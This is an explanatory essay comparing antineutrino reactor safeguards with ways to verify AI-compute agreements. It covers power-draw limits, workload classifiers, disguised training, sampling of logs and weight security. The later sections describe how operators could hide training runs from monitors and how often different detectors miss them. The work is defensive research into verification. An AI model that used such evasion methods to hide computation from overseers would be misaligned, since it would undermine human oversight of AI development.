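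In a 2018 paper on mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, Bernstein and colleagues simulated a 3,200 MW pressurised-water reactor and a 5-tonne detector 25 metres away. They assumed a background a quarter of the size of the signal, as at San Onofre. They compared each day's count with the count at the start of the cycle rather than fitting the energy spectrum. They then tested statistically whether the measurements were consistently above or below the prediction for the declared fuel.

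The test could distinguish cores whose share of MOX fuel differed by as little as 8 percentage points. It could also distinguish a full core made with weapons-grade plutonium from one made with reactor-grade plutonium within one 500-day cycle. It did not work well for distinguishing a core with 75% MOX fuel from one with 100%, because their predicted counts cross during the cycle.

Using relative counts makes the detector simpler and cheaper than one that has to measure the spectrum. But in the simplified simulations, all the fuel started fresh and the operator never rearranged it, whereas a working reactor contains fuel of several ages.

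Eight per cent of a core of nearly 200 assemblies is about 15 assemblies. The fuel in this study contained 2.5 to 5% plutonium, so 15 assemblies with roughly half a tonne of fuel each would hold between about 190 and 375 kg of plutonium, or at least 23 significant quantities. The test could therefore help verify a programme to use up tonnes of plutonium, but inspectors would still have to count the fresh assemblies to make sure none went missing.

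Inspectors at a fast breeder reactor want to know whether a uranium blanket surrounds the core. The low-energy antineutrinos from plutonium production would reveal it. The 2019 review by Bernstein and colleagues cites a calculation that a coherent-scattering detector of several tens of kilograms could reliably detect a blanket, but present detectors cannot register such low energies.

In 2025 a team at Virginia Tech proposed using antineutrino detectors to discover whether someone was secretly using a fusion power plant for weapons purposes, The Debrief reported in *Experts Warn of Potential Covert Misuse of Fusion Reactors*. Patrick Huber, who also worked on the North Korean and Arak studies, led the team. Fusion releases neutrons, which could turn uranium-238 placed nearby into plutonium.

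The physics is more favourable at a fusion plant than at a large fission reactor, where a detector has to find a tiny change in an enormous signal. The fusion reactions that engineers plan to use emit no antineutrinos, so any uranium that fissioned inside the plant would add a signal that should not be there. Inspectors would still have to allow for cosmic rays, nearby fission reactors and radioactivity that neutrons create in the plant's materials. A detector might be especially useful at a plant with no declared uranium or plutonium, because inspectors would have no fuel to count.

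### What a whole-core measurement leaves out

A detector outside the building receives antineutrinos from every assembly, so it can measure the core's power and average fuel composition but not where in the core the plutonium is. Detecting more antineutrinos would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't show which assembly the plutonium was in.

In the 200-assembly core above, plutonium builds up by about half a kilogram a day over an 18-month cycle. If an operator replaced two old assemblies with fresh ones, the core would look about two weeks younger than it was. Small errors in the declared fuel, the power history or the reactor model can produce the same core average, so an inspector would have to rule them out before concluding that 8 kg was missing. Reading the serial numbers would identify the two assemblies directly.

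The measurement also gives almost no information about fuel that has left the core. At an ordinary refuelling of this reactor, about 65 spent assemblies containing some 260 kg of plutonium go to the pool. The antineutrino count afterwards depends on the fuel now in the core, so it would be the same whether all 65 assemblies reached the pool or only 63 did. Spent fuel emits too few antineutrinos for the same detector to check the pool.

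This is a serious limitation because an operator can divert fuel without changing the core's normal composition. If bundles disappeared on their way from a CANDU reactor to storage, the core would still look normal. An antineutrino detector could reveal that the operator had begun discharging most of the fuel early, because the antineutrino count would rise, but bundle counters would reveal that too.

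### The dispute over usefulness

Christensen and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to antineutrino monitoring. Inspectors designed seals, cameras and item counts for ordinary conditions, so these methods perform well in comparisons that assume such conditions.

The Nu Tools study (2021) interviewed 41 experts in nuclear energy and security as prospective users of antineutrino detectors. It found no specific role for the detectors at most existing reactors, but it did find possible uses at advanced reactors and in future nuclear agreements. The interviews are good evidence of whether anyone would choose a detector over the methods already in use, though they cannot establish what it can measure.

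The finding fits the IAEA's apparent priorities. *Stand-off nuclear reactor monitoring with neutron detectors for safeguards and non-proliferation applications* (van der Ende, Li and colleagues, 2019) described the agency as "relatively satisfied" with its approach at most power reactors. The agency had higher priorities for its limited budget, including small modular reactors and the roughly 170 research reactors and critical assemblies under safeguards. Inspectors cannot regularly inventory the fuel in a small reactor with a sealed core, and molten salt reactors have no fuel assemblies to count.

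Antineutrino detectors would compete with neutron detectors at these reactors. Van der Ende and colleagues monitored a Canadian research reactor with neutron detectors that weighed only about 10 kg each. Neutrons are easier to detect than antineutrinos, but the surroundings affect them much more. A detector 17 metres from the core recorded between a quarter and a half as many neutrons as one 69 metres away, because there was more shielding between it and the core. An inspector measuring antineutrinos has to know the distance to the core but can ignore the shielding.

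The physicists' best answer to the Nu Tools finding predates the study. In 2019 Bernstein and colleagues wrote that continuity of knowledge is difficult to restore at a reactor, and that breaks seem to occur particularly in States that are new to safeguards or returning to them. Inspectors could use an antineutrino detector to examine the core after a break without opening the reactor.

This is a strong argument for a reactor like the one planned at Arak, where the expected error was well below 8 kg. The benefit would be smaller at a large power reactor. For a 3,000 MW light-water reactor such as Bushehr's, with a detector at the San Onofre distance of 24.5 metres, the formula gives an error of about 13 kg after 90 days. Inspectors could then detect a loss of about 22 kg, equivalent to five to six normally irradiated assemblies, with 90% confidence. They could rule out the replacement of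 a large part of the core months before the next refuelling, but they would still have to wait and count the assemblies to establish that every one was present.

A government that has just excluded inspectors may also refuse to host a detector. Negotiators could address this in advance by writing the detector into an agreement. The 2019 review suggests one possibility, a treaty banning further production of fissile material for weapons. Its verification might extend to reactors in nuclear-weapon States that have never been under full safeguards. An estimate of the plutonium in a core to within 1–2% could be useful where inspectors had no earlier fuel records.

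The improvements that the IAEA reported in 2025, such as remote data transmission, help prevent gaps in the ordinary safeguards record at existing reactors. As accidental gaps become rarer, the case for antineutrino detectors depends more on reactors where inspectors cannot count the fuel and on governments that interrupt inspectors' access.

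## Telling declared from repurposed use of AI chips

Inspectors at a data centre full of AI chips would face much the same problem as inspectors at a dual-purpose reactor, because the same chips can run a chatbot for paying customers, train a model that an international agreement would permit, or train one that it would forbid. No treaty yet restricts how States use AI chips, but researchers have begun to work out how inspectors could verify compliance with one, and some have studied IAEA safeguards as a precedent.

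An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, chips run the model on many examples, calculate how to change each weight to improve the results, and update the weights. Inference is the use of the model after training. Researchers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part, and call the total "compute".

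*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task much as the IAEA divides its own. Inspectors would have to check that declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Repurposing chips at a known data centre corresponds to undeclared production at a declared reactor.

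### Balancing the account

Compute accounting means reconciling the work AI chips could have done with the work declared for them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total to the US government twice a year, using this formula:

**compute = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips**

Ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation, meaning that they achieve 40% of their peak speed in practice. If the operator can account for only 90% of this, about 10²⁴ FLOP remain unexplained.

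The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The unexplained tenth would reach that total in about ten months. The United States introduced a higher reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 but rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

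The same percentage gap matters more in a larger data centre. With 100,000 chips, a 10% gap would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Reactor inspectors avoid this problem in large cores by counting fuel assemblies, but a finished calculation leaves no item to count.

Utilisation is the hardest part of the formula to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. One of their proposals avoids measuring it. Inspectors would assume that the operator did its declared work efficiently:

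**chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × achievable utilisation)**

In the example, the chips were active for 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares one training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for 6.25 million chip-hours and leaves 13% unexplained. If inspectors believe a skilled operator could have reached 50%, the run should have needed only 5 million, which leaves 31% unexplained. The operator may have hidden some work, or may have used its chips inefficiently. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators become more efficient, but acknowledge that this would mean transferring technology to them.

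*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such an audit. The data centre would keep a register of its chips' activities, and inspectors would verify entries by several methods. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours remained unverified to have allowed a violation.

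*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor for each chip that would count the chip's operations and attach a verifiable receipt to every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts from the start of training would give the total number of operations used to train a finished model. This would avoid having to guess utilisation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the overall design as still at an early stage.

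### What an electricity meter can establish

Inspectors could also meter the chips' electricity without relying on the operator's software. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used should limit the number of operations, just as a reactor's heat output limits the number of fissions. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how tight this limit is on Nvidia's A100 chips.

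The limit is loose because some operations need far more energy than others. The measured energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, since a chip uses much less energy to multiply 8-bit whole numbers than 32-bit fractional ones. The values of the numbers accounted for nearly another factor of two.

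A reactor's heat is a much better guide to its fissions than a chip's energy use is to its computation, because each fission releases nearly the same amount of heat. An inspector who knows a chip's energy use still has to find out what kind of operations it performed.

Kimpson and colleagues derived the largest amount of hidden work that an energy reading cannot exclude:

**hidden operations = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation**

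Overhead energy is the energy the chip uses for anything other than calculation. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The researchers assumed that inspectors had confirmed the declared work's number format. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The uncertainty in its energy use could then conceal operations equal to 90% of capacity, and the overhead energy could conceal another 26%. The total of 116% is possible because the hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster.

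This calculation uses the worst value of every quantity, and a real chip may not be able to reach them all at once. The team therefore also ran pairs of workloads that used the same energy, with undeclared operations in one workload of each pair. The undeclared operations reached 41% of capacity, so the true limit for this chip is between 41% and 116%. Much of the hidden work might be useless for training a leading model, which the researchers think would need at least a 16-bit format. Restricting hidden work to that format lowers the upper figure to 66%.

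Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty with more information. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What inspectors know | Hidden work they cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 34% |
| That any hidden work resembles the language-model calculations the team measured | 7.1% |
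| That the chip was active throughout | 5.9% |

The hidden share drops to 34% only if the operator's clock speed is known, and otherwise stays near 100%, because voltage and energy per operation both change with clock speed. No method ready for use can establish the clock speed without trusting the operator.

The study does not settle how to extend its results from one chip to a whole data centre. The 10,000 chips in the example could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month at peak speed. If the same shares applied to them, even 5.9% would be about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the unexplained tenth in the original account.

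### Recognising training from its pattern

A power record also shows how consumption rises and falls, which can help inspectors tell training from inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, taking about 10 million readings a second.

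The classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during weight updates, because the chip then spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four ways of disguising training. They fitted the classifier to three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the other. Adding a rule to detect the power drop raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, so an operator would have needed more chips or more time for the same work.

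Rahman and Tajdari achieved similar accuracy with sensors already built into the chips. They took readings once a second, such as power, temperature, memory use and data traffic in and out of the chip. Memory use helps identify training because training has to store intermediate results and data for updating the weights, as well as the weights themselves. In 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

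These built-in sensors are cheap to use, but the operator's software reads them, so Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to an uncooperative operator only if the chips are protected against false readings. An external probe avoids this problem, but inspectors would need access to the hardware to install and maintain it.

A classifier may also miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded only the declared work and flagged anything that looked different. In a test on one H200 with a small language model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and detection typically took 3 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

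One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They would have to combine readings from many chips or wait for a longer departure from the declared work, and either could make short departures harder to detect.

The method also depends on a sound reference recording. When Kimpson left out one kind of declared work, the monitor usually raised alarms whenever the chip did that work, so inspectors would notice the mistake. Other faults in the reference raised the alarm threshold so much that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of failure. Testing the monitor with known training exposed some of these faults, but not all. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the reference recording as carefully as reactor inspectors verify the fuel before they seal a core.

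At the scale of a whole data centre, the signals of individual chips merge. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating power cycle of a large training run, in which chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Each cycle takes roughly a second, but its length drifts as hardware warms up or slows down, so the researchers used a method that follows a changing frequency.

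In simulations with five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. If inspectors test every five-minute period, a 1% rate means about three false alarms a day. Over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small training experiments, that disguise increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267%.

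These results suggest that hidden training is both expensive and detectable, but the power data came from a modelled data centre. The method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can cause a false alarm.

### Traffic between chips and repeated samples

Chips must exchange far more data during large-scale training than when answering questions. For a model with 70 billion weights, a full set of proposed weight changes takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a 1,000-word answer takes up a few kilobytes. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that would record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. The taps could reveal much more than a power meter, but the researchers say suitable devices and analysis methods still need development.

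Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting traffic between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to other chips. It could still answer text requests but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Like a seal on a reactor, this limit would reduce what inspectors have to check inside. It would become less useful if developers found ways to train with less communication, a trend that Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties for verification.

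Inspectors could test the operator's log more directly by rerunning samples of the declared work. If 10% of the log's entries were false, checking 22 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one, provided each check was reliable. Inspectors would have to rerun the work on a computer that both sides trusted, since the samples might contain private data or valuable software.

*Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same AI model can produce different outputs on different chips, even with the same input and random seed (the starting value for the computer's random choices). The cause is often rounding. For instance, a calculator that keeps four digits gives 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, but 1,001 if it adds the two 0.4s together first. Different chips may add millions of numbers in different orders, and the small rounding differences can eventually change a word in the model's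 answer.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows for these differences. The test compares each token (a word or part of a word) with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced from the same random seed. It could detect when the model's weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. With 300 tokens, it had a better than 99.9% chance of rating a randomly chosen compressed case as more suspicious than a genuine one.

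Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible for inference if the operator fixes the random seeds, groups requests in the same way and uses whole-number arithmetic. Repeating logged work can show that entries in the log are true, but not that the log is complete. An operator could run every logged request as declared and use the remaining time for undeclared training. Inspectors therefore also need a separate estimate of the chips' total computation, just as they need other checks for undeclared production even when the fuel count is perfect.

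### When training generates text

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. In this form of training, a language model attempts a task many times, such as solving a mathematical problem. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the language model's weights change to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts uses the same kind of calculation as answering a customer.

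Suppose a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses 80% of its compute to generate attempts. If inspectors classed all text generation as inference, they would record only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The agreement would have to specify that compute used to generate text for improving a model counts towards the training total, and inspectors would need to find out where the text went.

In reinforcement learning, operators can also generate the text on some chips and update the weights on others. The chips that generate text might then show no sign of a weight update. In the experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson, every recording counted as training included at least one complete update, and neither experiment tested reinforcement learning. Their accuracy figures therefore do not apply to chips that only generate text for reinforcement learning.

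Network traffic might provide better evidence. Chips that generate attempts for training need new copies of the weights as the model is updated, whereas an ordinary service can keep the same weights for weeks. Re-running a sample would confirm which model produced a text, but not whether the text went to a customer or back into training.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and cites models' growing ability to improve their answers by computing for longer during inference. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect that agreements may eventually have to cover inference and later stages of training. Inspectors would then need to know what a model was doing, which is harder to determine with a meter than whether its weights were changing.

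### Chips compared with fuel

A chip register looks much like a reactor's fuel ledger. Chips have serial numbers and stay in known buildings, and inspectors could count them and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart say these inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. They prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips.

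Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had already proposed monitoring the supply chain so that nobody could collect large numbers of untracked chips. But chips that have escaped the register would be difficult to find. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

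A chip is more like the reactor than its fuel in that it does the work and remains available for the next job. A complete count would show that all the chips were still in the building, but not what they had calculated.

Signs of a chip's workload, such as its power draw, are the nearest equivalent of burnup, but they are lost unless someone records them while the chip is running. Spent fuel contains caesium-137 for decades, and a graphite reactor retains evidence of all the fuel it has ever burned. A chip has no known physical record of its past use. If the power meter failed last month, inspectors could not recover the missing readings by measuring the chip today.

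As a substitute, Shavit proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and that the developer keep enough information to prove how training produced them. Inspectors could then examine past training, but only if the snapshots were genuine and the records had survived, so the evidence would be more like a reactor's operating records than the isotopes in its fuel.

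Antineutrino and data-centre power measurements each give a total for many fuel assemblies or chips, so neither can identify which one caused a change. But a reactor operator can alter the antineutrino signal only by changing the reactor's power or fuel, whereas a data-centre operator can alter the power signal through software, even if this makes training much more expensive.

Chips can also switch between inference and training in seconds, much faster than a reactor can change fuel. Very short episodes matter only if there are many of them. Five seconds of training on all 10,000 chips in the example would perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it would take 500,000 such episodes to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would be looking for something like protracted diversion, and their instruments would have to record continuously because occasional visits would not be enough.

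The comparison between exported weights and discharged fuel is the weakest of all, because copying a model leaves the original in place. Removing a fuel assembly leaves a gap in the storage pool, and moving it requires heavy shielding. The 140 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would fit on a small portable drive, and anyone with enough chips could then run the model elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart propose strong security to keep a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre. A slow external connection would help, since sending 140 gigabytes at one megabyte a second would take about 39 hours. But inspectors could not use an inventory to make up for a gap of several days in the security record, because finding every authorised copy of the model would not show whether unauthorised copies exist. At a reactor, counting all the fuel can restore confidence that none is missing.

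### Moving thresholds, secrets and intent

A significant quantity of plutonium has a physical basis that changes little over time. A compute threshold is a rough proxy for how capable or dangerous a model might be, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. By then, an accounting gap that seemed tolerable when the agreement began could hide nearly an entire training run.

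Governments could lower the threshold, but that would bring more data centres under inspection. Baker and colleagues separate the technical question of whether someone obeyed a compute limit from the policy question of whether the limit reduces risk. Inspectors could judge compliance correctly even if the limit had become too high to be useful.

Reactor inspectors can read a fuel assembly's serial number without learning much that a competitor would want, but inspectors checking a training run may need the code, data and weights, which can be a company's most valuable secrets. Customer data may include medical records or classified information. Power meters reveal less, but they leave more uncertainty about how the operator used the chips.

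Baker and colleagues suggest running the sensitive checks on a small group of computers that both sides have inspected and jointly guard, and releasing only the result. They estimate that storing the records needed for inference checks would add 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. The main expense is therefore building computers that rival governments would trust, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

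Even a complete record of use would not establish intent. A reactor operator may discharge fuel early because of a leak, and an unexpected training run may be an engineer's test. The same model could help researchers find security flaws or help someone exploit them. Inspectors would have to infer intent from other evidence, such as what the operator declared, what the model could do and whether the operator cooperated.

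The IAEA's definition of diversion partly avoids this problem because it includes removal "for purposes unknown". An AI agreement could similarly treat too much unexplained compute as a breach, whatever its purpose. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on harmful intentions, but it would be fair only if honest operators could explain nearly all their compute. The uncertainty about utilisation and energy suggests that many could not yet.

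### The dispute over the nuclear precedent

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) makes the most detailed case for learning from nuclear inspections. He found no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems, including comprehensive IAEA safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol. The weaker safeguards before the protocol had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

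This record is encouraging, although nobody can count undiscovered violations, and Baker knew of only a few serious attempts at cheating. He thought that AI verification could become about as difficult as nuclear weapons verification had been if researchers first developed secure and affordable ways to check chips, and if governments started with a limited system that they could expand.

Baker argued that governments had already accepted comparable intrusions. Nearly all had disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He estimated that direct inspection costs for large data centres could be similar to or lower than those for nuclear non-proliferation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the NPT and the IAEA as one of the strongest precedents,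 because they combine legal commitments with independent inspections.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. It finds no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes from an AI system before they happen.

That objection is strong against an agreement that promises to keep models harmless, but weaker against a limit on compute, because electricity and chip-hours are physical quantities. Nuclear inspectors also measure something physical, the material a weapon would require, rather than the harm a government might cause. The critics are right, though, that compute is much less closely tied to harm than plutonium is to a bomb.

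*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies speed as the main difference between nuclear technology and AI. Building a nuclear programme requires rare materials and complex facilities, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public. The paper therefore questions whether treaties like those for nuclear weapons could keep up with AI. This objection applies mainly to models that already exist. Training a new one at the largest scale still takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so inspectors have hardware to look for and time to find it.

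The experiments of 2026 support parts of both positions. Instruments recognised training on a single chip with high accuracy, but the energy study, which Baker himself co-wrote, found that a power meter could miss hidden work equal to at least 41% of a chip's capacity. None of the experiments tested a working data centre whose operator was trying to mislead inspectors. A blind trial at a real facility, with a declared workload and undisclosed training on some of the chips, would better test whether methods modelled on reactor safeguards can work there.
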